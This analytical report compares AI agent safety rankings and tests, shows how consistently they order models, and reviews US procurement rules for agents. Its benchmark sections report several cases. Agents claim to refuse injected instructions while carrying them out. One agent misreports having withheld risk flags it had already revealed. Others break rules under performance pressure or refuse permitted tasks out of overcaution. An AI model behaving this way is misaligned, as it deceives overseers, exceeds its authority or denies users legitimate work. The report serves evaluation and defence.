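Reco, which sells security for business software, has published a ranking that also covers tool calls. *Your Model Choice Is a Security Decision* (Alfasi, 2026) reports 11,125 tests of 39 models placed in the same agents. Overall risk ranged from 0.036 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.759 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In one test, GPT-5.4 mini wrote that it could not follow instructions embedded in an email, but in the same turn it ran all four searches in those instructions. The searches gathered confidential files without sending them anywhere,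 but a ranking based on the model's words would have counted the test as a success.

Each model was run through about 285 tests, spread over five kinds of risk and three routes of attack. If the tests were spread evenly, each combination had 19, and a model that passed all 19 could still have a failure rate of about 15%. The ranking can distinguish the top models from the bottom ones, but it can't show that a model is safe against one particular threat.

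The security company F5 publishes the table that looks most useful to a buyer. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* lists two security scores out of 100 alongside performance and cost. CASI measures how easily common attacks can get harmful or forbidden output from a model, so it mainly grades text. ARS is meant for agents. According to F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboards*, automated attackers probe the system over many steps, and the score reflects how sophisticated the attackers have to be, how long the system resists and how much it reveals when an attack fails. F5's description doesn't mention checking the tested model's own tool calls.

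CASI scores can move a long way in a month:

| Model | May 2026 | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.3 | 93.6 | 92.5 | 97.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 92.4 | 77.6 | 81.1 | 93.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 91.5 | 74.7 | 76.1 | 91.7 |

These score changes more likely came from changes in F5's attacks or scoring than from changes in the models, though F5 attributes them to the models in its commentary. All three scores fell and recovered at about the same time, and Qwen3.5 is an open-weight model whose parameters stay the same from month to month. A buyer that required a score of 80 would have accepted GPT-5.4 Nano in May, rejected it in June and July, and accepted it again in August.

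F5 promises the latest ARS scores every month in *AI Leaderboards*, yet Claude Haiku 4.5 had exactly 94.57 in every table from November 2025 to June 2026, which suggests that F5 was reusing an old result. Claude Sonnet 5 led in July with 98.26 but was missing from the August top ten, where the lowest score was 83.09. Either its score had fallen by more than 15 points or F5 had left it out.

F5 also combines security and price in a figure called "cost of security". The published numbers fit the token price divided by the CASI score as a fraction. For Claude Fable 5, that is 60 / 0.98, or about 61. Halving a model's security score therefore has the same effect as doubling its price. If GPT-5.4 Nano's score fell to 10, its price of about 1.45 would still give it a figure of 14.5, making it look four times better value than Fable 5. That weighting is unsuitable for a shop that could lose $480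 on a single refund.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures a model's security by estimating what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of harmful requests about, for example, chemical weapons or hacking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted attacks costing up to an estimated $14,000. The scores concern what the models write, so they don't show whether an agent would pay a thief. A similar figure for hijacking agents would be useful because a shop could compare the cost of an attack with what a thief stands to gain.

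| Ranking | Owner | What it scores | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's contest | Security firm, with developers as sponsors | Tool calls, and usually whether the agent hid them | Six rounds up to August 2026 |
| Snyk's risk scores | Security vendor | Actions where possible, otherwise text | As new test runs finish |
| Reco's ranking | Security vendor | Tool calls and text | One set of results, July 2026 |
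| F5's CASI and ARS | Security vendor | Text (CASI), resistance to automated attackers (ARS) | Monthly, with some old results |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | Nonprofit | Text | Launched July 2026, with updates promised |

All five rankings measure what a model does when someone attacks it or tries to misuse it, so none would detect an agent that splits a refund on its own initiative. Hofer and colleagues say that Snyk currently leaves out most harm that occurs without an attacker but plans to add it.

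A buyer can compare agents on overreach using AutomationBench-AA or Princeton HAL's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The Princeton ranking covers 11 agents working in airline customer service, which is close to the refund desk. It lists each agent's accuracy and policy compliance. Compliance ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, and the more accurate agents generally complied more.

### How an average hides a bad result

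Many rankings boil several tests down to one number. Lamb-Bench, from the security company Superagent, averages three scores for each model. Two of the models in Zabihi (2025), in *Introducing Lamb-Bench*, end up with the same average:

| | Grok 4 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to malicious prompts | 98 | 92 |
| Protection of sensitive data | 42 | 64 |
| Factual accuracy | 96 | 80 |
| **Average** | **78.7** | **78.7** |
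| 100 minus the root mean square of the failure rates | 66 | 76 |
| Lowest score | 42 | 64 |

On Lamb-Bench, Grok 4 failed 58% of the data-protection tests and GPT-4o mini failed 36%, but averaging hides this difference. To avoid this problem, Snyk squares its risk scores, averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives large failures more weight. Applying this method to Lamb-Bench's failure rates puts GPT-4o mini ten points ahead of Grok 4.

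Lamb-Bench's data-protection score concerns what a model writes, but an average would hide a weakness in actions in the same way. If a model scored 98 for refusing harmful requests, 96 for accuracy and 42 for staying within its refund limit, its average would be 79, a C+ in an American school, even though it broke the limit in 58% of tests. Adding more text tests would hide the weakness further. With five text scores of 97 and the same 42 for actions, the average would rise to 88, a B+.

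Weighting by severity can also make a bad result look better. In Princeton's ranking, the agents with the lowest compliance score, 0.78, have an overall safety score of 0.87. The figures fit a formula that multiplies the rate of violations by their severity, so agents that commit frequent but minor violations still score fairly well. That is reasonable for a general ranking, but a buyer who cares about one specific rule needs the compliance figure for that rule.

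Adding a column for the lowest score next to the average would fix most of this. Buyers can also find the lowest score themselves if the ranking's owner publishes the sub-scores.

### When the owner sells protection

Security vendors gain when every model looks unsafe. Zabihi tells buyers that they need safety layers beyond the model itself, then invites them to book a test of their own agent. F5 offers to test customers' systems with the red-teaming it uses for its rankings, and sells tools to monitor AI in use. Such vendors have a reason to choose harsh attacks and thresholds that make the results look alarming. They have less reason to favor one developer's model over another's, so the order of the models is probably more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

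Gray Swan has a different conflict of interest: some developers whose models it ranks also sponsor the contest. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the paper's co-authors. The disguised names and automatic checks limit a sponsor's influence on the result. But Gray Swan also gives participating developers the attacks that worked on their own models, and they can train against these before the next round. Scores may therefore improve partly because the models have been trained on the contest's earlier attacks.

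The vendors' best defense is their supply of new attacks. F5 says that CalypsoAI, a company it acquired, adds more than 10,000 attack prompts to its library each month. Even CAISI turned to Gray Swan's contest for data to improve its own tests. An impartial ranking could still miss important attacks if its owner lacked such a supply.

As with CAISI's HijackEval, secrecy makes the scores hard for outsiders to check. Gray Swan has published its test environment and 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model but on no closed model. It withholds the other attacks but offers to run the full set on request. A buyer considering a large contract could request this, or ask the model's developer to request it and share the result.

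## Whether different safety tests rank models alike

A safety ranking helps a buyer only if another fair test would put the models in roughly the same order. Several studies from 2026 check this by giving the same models different tests, or the same test in different forms. The best and worst models are mostly the same across tests of similar behavior, but often change when the tests measure different behavior.

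### What models write and what they do

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, scored the same runs for written refusals and for forbidden tool calls. They sent six models improper requests in six regulated fields, such as a request for the records of patients in a drug trial, and gave them tools that could fetch the data. A program checked each run for forbidden calls and checked whether the final message refused the request without revealing personal data. Every model sometimes made a forbidden call and then refused in writing.

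GPT-5.2 did this most often. With instructions that encouraged tool use, it refused in writing in 266 runs but made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). The rate was 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 34% and 53% for the other four models. Instructions that stressed safety lowered the rates to between 1% and 31%. Some of these cases are fairly mild, because many of the forbidden calls only looked up data, and reading a record without sharing it does less harm than paying a thief.

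Still, ranking models by their written refusals would give a buyer the wrong order. The published figures imply that, when encouraged to use tools, GPT-5.2 refused in writing in about 35% of runs, second only to Claude, while DeepSeek V3.2 did so in fewer than 5%. But DeepSeek avoided forbidden tool calls in 50% of runs, and GPT-5.2 in only 16%.

Cartagena and Teixeira also tried software that blocks forbidden calls and removes personal data from what the tools return. Cartagena develops this software as an open-source project. With neutral instructions, it cut the share of runs that leaked personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. It had no measurable effect on how often models attempted a forbidden call. This was almost inevitable, because a run counted as unsafe from the first forbidden attempt, before a block could deter the model.

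Two papers from autumn 2026 examine why a model's actions don't always match its words. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models the same office scenarios in two forms. In one form, the model judged whether to allow or block a proposed tool call, and in the other it chose among several calls. All three models sometimes preferred a call to the alternatives even though they judged that it should be blocked.

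Information about the danger was still present in the models' internal activity when they chose an action. A simple classifier trained on a model's activity while it was judging could pick out many of the unsafe cases from its activity while it was choosing. But when Chen and colleagues altered that activity to push the model toward the judgment "block", its choice of action changed less than 11% as much as when they pushed directly on the choice. They measured preferences from the probabilities the models gave to each call, and the models did not carry the calls out. Still, the result suggests that asking an agent to explain a shop's refund policy may not show whether it will follow the policy.

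*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested seven small open-weight models by giving them harmful requests and a tool for fetching web pages. The models wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of the tool calls they made on those requests. This figure isn't comparable with GPT-5.2's 79%, which is a share of refusals rather than of tool calls.

Counting only tool calls can also mislead. Mistral-7B fetched a page for 7.8% of the harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models, but it often gave a harmful answer without fetching one. Its overall rate of harmful answers was 67.2%, the third highest. Safety in text and safety in action are still partly linked, since training on plain written refusals also reduced harmful tool calls in three cases where the model still used the tool for harmless requests.

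### How to measure agreement between rankings

Changing an agent's instructions can be enough to reorder the models. These are the shares of runs without a forbidden call in Cartagena and Teixeira's test:

| Model | Neutral instructions | Instructions stressing safety | Instructions encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
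| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

A rank correlation measures how similar two orders are. One common version, Kendall's τ (tau), goes through every pair of models and checks whether the same one comes out ahead both times:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The value of τ is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly reversed orders, and near 0 for unrelated orders. Six models make 15 pairs. Between the neutral and safety columns, 12 pairs keep their order and 3 reverse, so τ is 0.6. Between the safety and tool-use columns, 8 keep their order and 7 reverse, so τ is 0.07. Only one of those seven reversals, between GLM and Grok, involves a gap small enough to be due to chance.

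Claude led all three columns, mostly because it often made no tool calls. With neutral instructions, it made none in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one tool call, all six models did badly, avoiding forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage comes mainly from avoiding tools, not from better judgment. That seems a little harsh, because in most of these fields any look at the data was forbidden, so making no call was the right response. But on permitted tasks the study counted forbidden calls, not finished jobs, so its results can't be used to estimate how much useful work Claude's caution would prevent.

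### Twelve models on four tests

In May 2026, Li and colleagues compared 12 models on four existing tests. AgentHarm tests how agents respond to users with bad intentions, and AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether agents can be hijacked. ODCV-Bench puts agents under pressure to meet a performance target and counts how often they break legal, ethical or safety rules to do so.

The study measured agreement among all four rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). W was 0.10, below the average of about 0.25 expected from four unrelated rankings. None of the six rank correlations between pairs of tests was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The strongest was −0.53, between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench.

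Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly change places:

| Model | Hijacked in InjecAgent | Broke rules in ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 45% |

The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap on either test. A shop worried about doctored receipts would choose Gemini, and one worried about an agent under pressure to close cases quickly would choose Llama.

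The overall result is much less certain. InjecAgent hardly ranks the models, because ten of the 12 tie at zero. On AgentHarm, ten of the 11 models with a score fall between 4% and 20%. Each model was tested on only 50 tasks, so most of those differences could be due to chance.

The AgentDojo scores may also be reversed. According to Li and colleagues, attacks succeeded every time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and least often (40%) against Grok 4.20, the worst model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench. Yet in a 2025 run of Debenedetti and colleagues' AgentDojo, attacks succeeded only 8.5% of the time against the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The documentation for that version of the test describes its "security" score in two opposite ways, as the agent avoiding the attacker's goal and as the attack success rate, so it would be easy to mix them up.

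Li and colleagues say the perfect attack rates are real, because very capable agents follow every instruction, including planted ones. They note that AgentDojo's environments rank the models consistently, but the rankings would be just as consistent if the scores were reversed.

An error of this kind would change the main finding. W, recalculated from the published scores with a correction for ties, is 0.19 as the scores stand and 0.56 with AgentDojo reversed. Much of the higher figure comes from Grok 4.20, which would then be last or nearly last on every test. Without Grok, the tests' agreement on the remaining models could be due to chance. The study therefore gives good evidence that particular models can rank differently on different tests, but weak evidence that the four rankings are unrelated.

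### How chance can reorder models

A small set of models can produce a strong correlation by chance. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared AgentHarm with R-Judge, which asks a model to spot unsafe behavior in records of other agents' work. Across seven models, Spearman's rank correlation, which also runs from −1 to 1, was −0.64. That would suggest that models better at recognizing harmless records were worse at refusing harmful tasks. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, whether positive or negative.

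A test also needs enough cases to tell models apart. If one model truly fails 10% of the time and another 30%, about 60 cases per model give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Telling 2% from 5% takes about 590 cases per model. Leading models are often that close, so a buyer should treat small gaps in a test with few cases as ties.

The scoring rule can also rank a useless strategy above models with some skill. On R-Judge, a model that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.690 and beat five of the 21 models with usable results, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. This happens because the test's headline score gives no direct credit for recognizing a harmless record.

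### The same scenarios in two pipelines

In a joint test from 2026, Singapore's and Korea's AI safety institutes separated the effect of the test software from that of the scenarios. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes the test. Each institute wrote six scenarios of ordinary work in which an agent could leak data without any attacker, and ran all 12 in its own pipeline. Both used the same three unnamed models, the same scoring criteria and the same AI judge, and ran each model ten times on each scenario. But they built the tools separately and simulated the user differently.

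The share of runs both fully correct and fully safe ranged from 16.7% to 58.3% in Singapore's pipeline and from 15% to 35% in Korea's:

| Scenarios | Model | Correct and safe, Singapore's pipeline | Correct and safe, Korea's pipeline | Safe, Singapore's pipeline | Safe, Korea's pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 51.7% | 56.7% |
| | B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 100% | 98.3% |
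| | C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 55.0% | 47.5% |
| Korea's six | A | 21.4% | 20.0% | 46.4% | 40.0% |
| | B | 36.4% | 31.7% | 60.0% | 52.9% |
| | C | 19.2% | 18.3% | 36.5% | 38.0% |

Baek and colleagues see these differences as a sign that results are hard to reproduce. The table is more encouraging for a buyer who only wants to choose a model, because Model B led on the combined measure in both pipelines, whichever institute's scenarios were used. Its large drop on Singapore's scenarios, from 35 of 60 runs to 21, came from mistakes in doing the tasks, since it was fully safe in all 60 runs in one pipeline and 59 in the other. Across the table, the share of fully safe runs differed by at most 7.5 percentage points between pipelines.

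Models A and C swapped ranks on the combined measure when the scenarios changed, but not when the pipeline changed. The gaps between them are small, so the swap could be due to chance. A buyer could reasonably choose B based on either institute's results, but neither set is enough to choose between A and C.

The two versions of AgentDojo show a similar pattern. In the original, attacks succeeded 47.7% of the time against GPT-4o and 7.3% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the version rebuilt for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, the rates were 31.4% and 8.5%. Claude was safer in both, but GPT-4o's rate went from more than six times Claude's to less than four times.

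### How much depends on the judge

Human reviewers checked a tenth of the joint test's runs and agreed with the AI judge on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's pipeline and 95.6% in Korea's. Most disagreements were about interpretation. In one case, an agent read only the titles of some software issues and so never saw the sensitive data inside them. The judge counted this as safe handling, but the human reviewer said the run hadn't tested how the agent handled sensitive data.

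The institutes' judge answered precise yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email contained an API key, and could read the whole run. In a refund scenario, an agent wrote in its reasoning that it must not tell the customer about internal risk flags, but then listed the flags in its reply and reported that it had not revealed them. A judge that read only that report would have passed the agent.

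Vaguer criteria leave more to the judge. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) had 13 open models answer each prompt from five tests of harmful text once, then scored the same answers with all five tests' methods. On one test's prompts, its own method rated 97% of the answers unsafe, while the strictest of the other four rated about 12% unsafe.

Changing the scoring method shifted the models' unsafe rates more than changing the prompts did, although with 13 models the evidence is only suggestive. The models at the top and bottom of the rankings stayed near their places, while those in the middle moved more. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, but a model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions. These tests concern text. Agent tests in which a program checks the tool calls leave much less room for interpretation,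 but those that rely on an AI judge could have the same problem.

### Blocking bad actions and finishing good ones

A safety ranking can be perfectly reproducible and still mislead a buyer if it ignores over-refusal, as GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 showed in AgentBoundary. In that test, published in September 2026, Yang and colleagues ran 17 combinations of model and surrounding software on 1,000 sets of matched tasks. These are some of the results:

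| Model | Safe on forbidden tasks that looked routine | Completed permitted tasks that looked risky |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.5% | 28.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.4% | 37.1% |
| Grok 4.5 | 95.7% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 83.6% | 55.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 66.4% | 90.2% |

The top three models are practically tied on safety but differ in how much work they finish. If 100 of the shop's daily refunds are permitted but look suspicious, GPT-5.5 would leave 30 more of them undone than Kimi K3 at these rates. If each takes an employee five minutes, that adds two and a half hours of work a day. The real difference could be smaller, because Yang and colleagues built their tasks from harmful requests, many of them about cybercrime, and few refunds look that alarming.

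A buyer also cannot predict a model's completion rate from its safety score. Across the eight models that Yang and colleagues tested through APIs, the rank correlation between the two is −0.04.

Comparing the two versions of Qwen helps to separate caution from lack of skill. The uncensored version completed 90.2% of the permitted tasks, so the tasks were clearly doable, and the standard version's 37.1% is probably due mostly to caution. But the uncensored version also failed on a third of the forbidden tasks, so the shop would be unwise to remove the caution altogether.

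The software around a model can improve safety or task completion without hurting the other. GPT-5.5 completed 36.6% of the permitted tasks inside OpenClaw, an agent program that pushes the model to keep using tools until the job is done, and its safety score stayed at 99.5%. Inside DeepSeek's own agent software, however, DeepSeek V4 Pro's safety score rose to 94.3% while its completion rate fell to 45.6%. Yang and colleagues trained a small add-on that revises an agent's reasoning before each action. Across ten combinations, it raised completion of the permitted tasks by an average of 18.2 points and safety on the forbidden ones by 5.4 points.

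### One relevant test or a universal order

Wang, Han and colleagues write that disagreement between the tests in their results is expected, because the tests measure different behavior, and that it doesn't make any of them invalid. On this view, a buyer should find the test closest to the job and ignore the rest. A shop that needs a refund agent, for example, doesn't need to know which model is safest at everything.

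The evidence mostly supports this. In Li and colleagues' study, AgentDojo's banking, travel, Slack and office environments ranked the models very similarly, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.92. These correlations would be the same if all the scores were reversed. Wang, Han and colleagues found a correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate test of whether models give in to harmful requests, after adjusting for the models' general knowledge. Their interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97, so the true correlation could be much lower, but the estimate contrasts with the +0.02 between AgentHarm and R-Judge.

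One test is rarely enough, though, because most jobs carry more than one risk. The refund desk needs a hijacking test, an overreach test and a measure of permitted work completed. If different models do best on them, the shop has to decide which failures it can prevent in other ways. For example, its payment software can enforce the $100 limit, so the shop could accept a model that overreaches slightly more often if it is harder to hijack. The tests should also use the shop's own instructions, because a few sentences changed the results for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek so much.

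The reply works less well for a company that chooses one default model for dozens of different agents, or for a software seller whose customers will use the same model in ways it can't foresee. Neither has a single relevant test, and an average across tests would hide the kind of weakness that separates Llama 4 Maverick from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Either could allow two or three models instead of one and choose among them for each job.

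## Government purchasing rules and what they ask about agents

A supplier can decline to tell a private buyer how often its agents exceed their permissions, but a government can make that disclosure a condition of sale. US and European rules already require suppliers to provide many documents about their models, and US agencies have gained rights to test the models. But none of these rules requires a supplier to tell the buyer how often its agents take unauthorized actions.

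Suppose a federal agency wants an agent to refund permit fees and, like the shop, requires a supervisor to approve any refund over $100.

### A duty to test before buying

The agency would start with M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). This is the main memo on buying AI from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies. It covers contracts that agencies put out to bid from September 30, 2025, and excludes intelligence agencies and national security systems.

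Before choosing a supplier, agencies must test the systems on offer "to the greatest extent practicable". The contract must let the agency check the system's performance and risks regularly, for example every quarter. For its own evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined itself. This data should resemble real use as closely as possible, and the vendor should not have access to it. Vendors must provide the access and time needed for these evaluations.

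This avoids several weaknesses of published tests. The vendor can't train its model on the cases, the model is less likely to recognize a test, and the agency tests the product it would actually use. To lower the limit on the failure rate to 0.1%, the permit office would need 3,000 cases. It could take them from its old refund requests and add doctored receipts to some.

However, the memo lets the agency choose what to test. An agency could meet the requirement by checking only whether the agent's letters were accurate, without examining any tool calls. The agency may also let the vendor do the testing, if the results are detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce where practicable.

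Vendors must supply more documentation for "high-impact" uses, in which an AI system's output is the main basis for decisions or actions that seriously affect things like people's rights, safety or access to government services. An agent that decided benefit claims would probably qualify, but one that refunded permit fees probably would not.

The memo may not cover some agents. It exempts common commercial products that have substantial uses apart from AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. An agency could therefore get an agent as a new feature of its office software without testing it under these rules.

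Private buyers don't benefit from the tests either. Contracts can't stop an agency from sharing a vendor's test results internally, but the memo doesn't require anyone to publish them, and only executive-branch agencies can use its shared repository of purchasing advice. Ten agencies could find the same weakness in a refund agent, and a shop buying that agent might never hear of it.

Vought also encourages agencies to link payment to performance and to require vendors to meet a standard before installing a new version. To reward action safety, an agency could, for example, pay a bonus for every month with fewer than one unauthorized refund per 1,000 requests. It would also need a target for completing permitted refunds, to guard against an agent that refuses too many of them.

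### The documents agencies must request

OMB's second memo, M-26-04, has a narrower purpose. It carries out a July 2025 executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral. Under Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, agencies must request four things from anyone selling them a language model:

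- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the product;
- a model, system or data card;
- tutorials, developer guides or similar help for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles.

Only the card is likely to contain evidence about an agent's actions. An agency considering Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra would receive the hijacking and overreach results that Anthropic and OpenAI already publish. The memo doesn't specify which tests a card must include, so a card with no agent tests would also satisfy the request. If the agency buys through a reseller, what it receives also depends on whether the developer is willing to cooperate.

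Agencies may request more, but the memo tells them to focus on information "directly relevant" to truthfulness and neutrality. Its examples include bias tests, scores for honesty and accuracy, and attempts to provoke biased output. A request for hijacking rates would not fit well with these examples.

A footnote offers a better option, letting an agency use suppliers' disclosures to compare bids on other grounds if its call for bids lists them. The permit office could announce that resistance to hijacking would count for a fifth of each bidder's score. It could use the tests it runs under M-25-22 to fill gaps in the cards. Neither memo points agencies to CAISI's hijacking tests.

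Under the memo, agencies should treat its requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate the contract of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. An agency could use this to end a contract if the vendor refuses to fix a biased chatbot, but it would have to rely on other terms to end one over an agent that overpays refunds.

In May 2026, the Energy Department made memo M-26-04 the basis of a mandatory policy for the whole department, with internal controls and documentation standards (DOE, 2026). The policy covers developing and operating AI systems as well as buying them. The memo expires on December 11, 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise.

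### A record of what the agent did

Of the US rules covered here, only the one from the General Services Administration (GSA) has terms written for agents. GSA negotiates contracts that agencies across the government use. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA adopted its AI clause, effective October 19, without waiting for formal rulemaking. The clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley, lists agentic systems among the products the clause covers, along with document and productivity tools in which a language model is a material feature. The clause applies when the model processes government data. An agent inside office software could therefore fall under GSA's clause even if it is exempt from M-25-22.

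*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post about what private buyers could copy, describes the terms for agents. The contractor must supply a summary of the intermediate actions that the system recorded, the models it used and the sources it consulted. The summary must be available through a documented API, with an audit trail for administrators. The clause includes a warning that such a record is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

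For action safety, a reliable list of tool calls is more useful than an explanation. The permit office could search that list for applications with refunds totaling more than $100 and no approval, including refunds split into smaller amounts. It could then calculate its own overreach rate from real cases.

An agency gets the record only after the agent has started work, so it can't use the record to choose between bidders unless the bidders agree to a trial. The duty also covers only functions that the system performs and records, so a vendor that logs less has to provide less. If a required feature doesn't exist when the contract begins, the vendor can promise its best efforts to build it and provide a stopgap. Zava sensibly advises requesting one of these summaries during a pilot and checking what is missing.

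The clause also lets the government run automated tests on the system as its own staff use it. The permitted subjects, which Will quotes, include bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". That list is broad enough to cover hijacking and overreach. But the clause doesn't require the government to run any tests, and it sets no failure rate at which a model becomes ineligible.

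### When the supplier changes the model

The same clause helps buyers decide whether to accept a supplier's next model, the most common decision about models in large organizations. Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days if the change is major and 15 if it is minor.

Fifteen days is enough to compare the two models if the agency already has its tests ready. The permit office would need about 2,300 cases per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in unauthorized refunds from 1% to 2%. At 4.5 cents a case, the higher of the earlier estimates for the shop's refunds, running both models would cost about $200. Writing realistic cases and deciding what counts as a failure would take much longer, and an agency that started this work when the notice arrived could easily use up the fifteen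 days.

Agencies that buy through an intermediary get less protection. If another company controls the model's retirement, the contractor only has to tell the agency within five business days and do its best to arrange access to the successor. Some developers give longer notice than the clause requires. According to Zava, Anthropic told developers on September 30 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 61 days later.

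A model can also change while keeping the same name. The contractor has seven days to report a material change that weakens the model's guardrails or makes its output less truthful. The notice must describe how the contractor evaluated the change and what harm it found. The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change. If identifying it took 30 days and reporting it took another seven, the permit office could process 37,000 refunds, at 1,000 a day, before hearing about the change.

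The government can suspend use of a model at any time. An earlier draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. If the government ends a contract for cause, the contractor is liable for the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the value of the affected order.

GSA's clause is stricter about a model's origin than about its conduct. It sets requirements on foreign ownership and control, which contractors don't have to pass on to suppliers of fully open models, meaning those released with their code and training data as well as their weights. The exception doesn't cover models released with only their weights. M-25-22 also directs agencies to buy American where the law allows, and two House committee chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work. A model's origin is easier to check than its failure rate, but it can't help the permit office choose between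 two American models.

### State contracts

State governments seem to ask for less. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analyzes more than 1,000 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. It classes 77% of their provisions as boilerplate, while transparency accounts for 5.3%, cybersecurity for 3.0%, and fairness and accountability for 2.4%.

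These percentages are shares of provisions, so they don't show how many contracts lack protection. One well-written security clause in a contract with 100 provisions would count as only 1%. The percentages also don't separate agents from other AI systems, and an older contract for software that scores applications would have had no reason to mention tool calls.

The length of the contracts is a clearer problem, since some run for a decade or more. In November, Anthropic retired the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 dated September 2025, after about 14 months. At that pace, a ten-year contract would outlast eight successive models, so a safety result attached at signing would be out of date for most of the contract.

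States also copy each other's terms. In a cooperative purchase, one state negotiates a contract that other states and cities can adopt without running their own competition. Weak terms can spread this way, but so could a requirement to test every new model for overreach.

The Federation of American Scientists recommends standard clauses, closer review of riskier systems, and a fact sheet from every AI vendor as a condition of contract award and renewal. The fact sheet is the most promising of these for action safety because vendors would have to update it at each renewal. It would need to specify a test, or vendors would report whichever results suited them.

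### The White House Accord

The largest US developers have also made promises to the federal government outside any contract. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI, the developer of Grok) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. On December 3, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

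The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards, and what they will check has not been decided. An audit of internal controls usually checks whether a company follows its own procedures. An auditor could confirm that a developer tests every model for hijacking before release, but a buyer would still not know whether attacks succeeded 2% or 20% of the time. Audits could be more useful if they also verified the figures in system cards.

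The Accord is voluntary and is not a purchasing rule. Agencies could enforce it by requiring an audit report as a condition of sale, but its announced deadlines don't include that step.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic lost government business over its rules on how customers could use its models. The Pentagon demanded that the company allow "all lawful purposes", and when it refused, the administration ordered agencies to stop using its technology. The law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls this a "very public breakup". The Pentagon also labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

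Anthropic had insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person involved, and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI can piece together from scattered data. The Pentagon held that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a private company should not have a veto over lawful operations.

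Both sides had a reasonable concern. A commander can't depend on a tool whose supplier might object halfway through an operation. But a supplier that knows its product is unreliable for a job has good reason not to sell it for that job. The buyer could have gone to a competitor, as private customers do when they dislike a supplier's terms. The order went well beyond that, because it also applied to agencies with no interest in weapons or surveillance.

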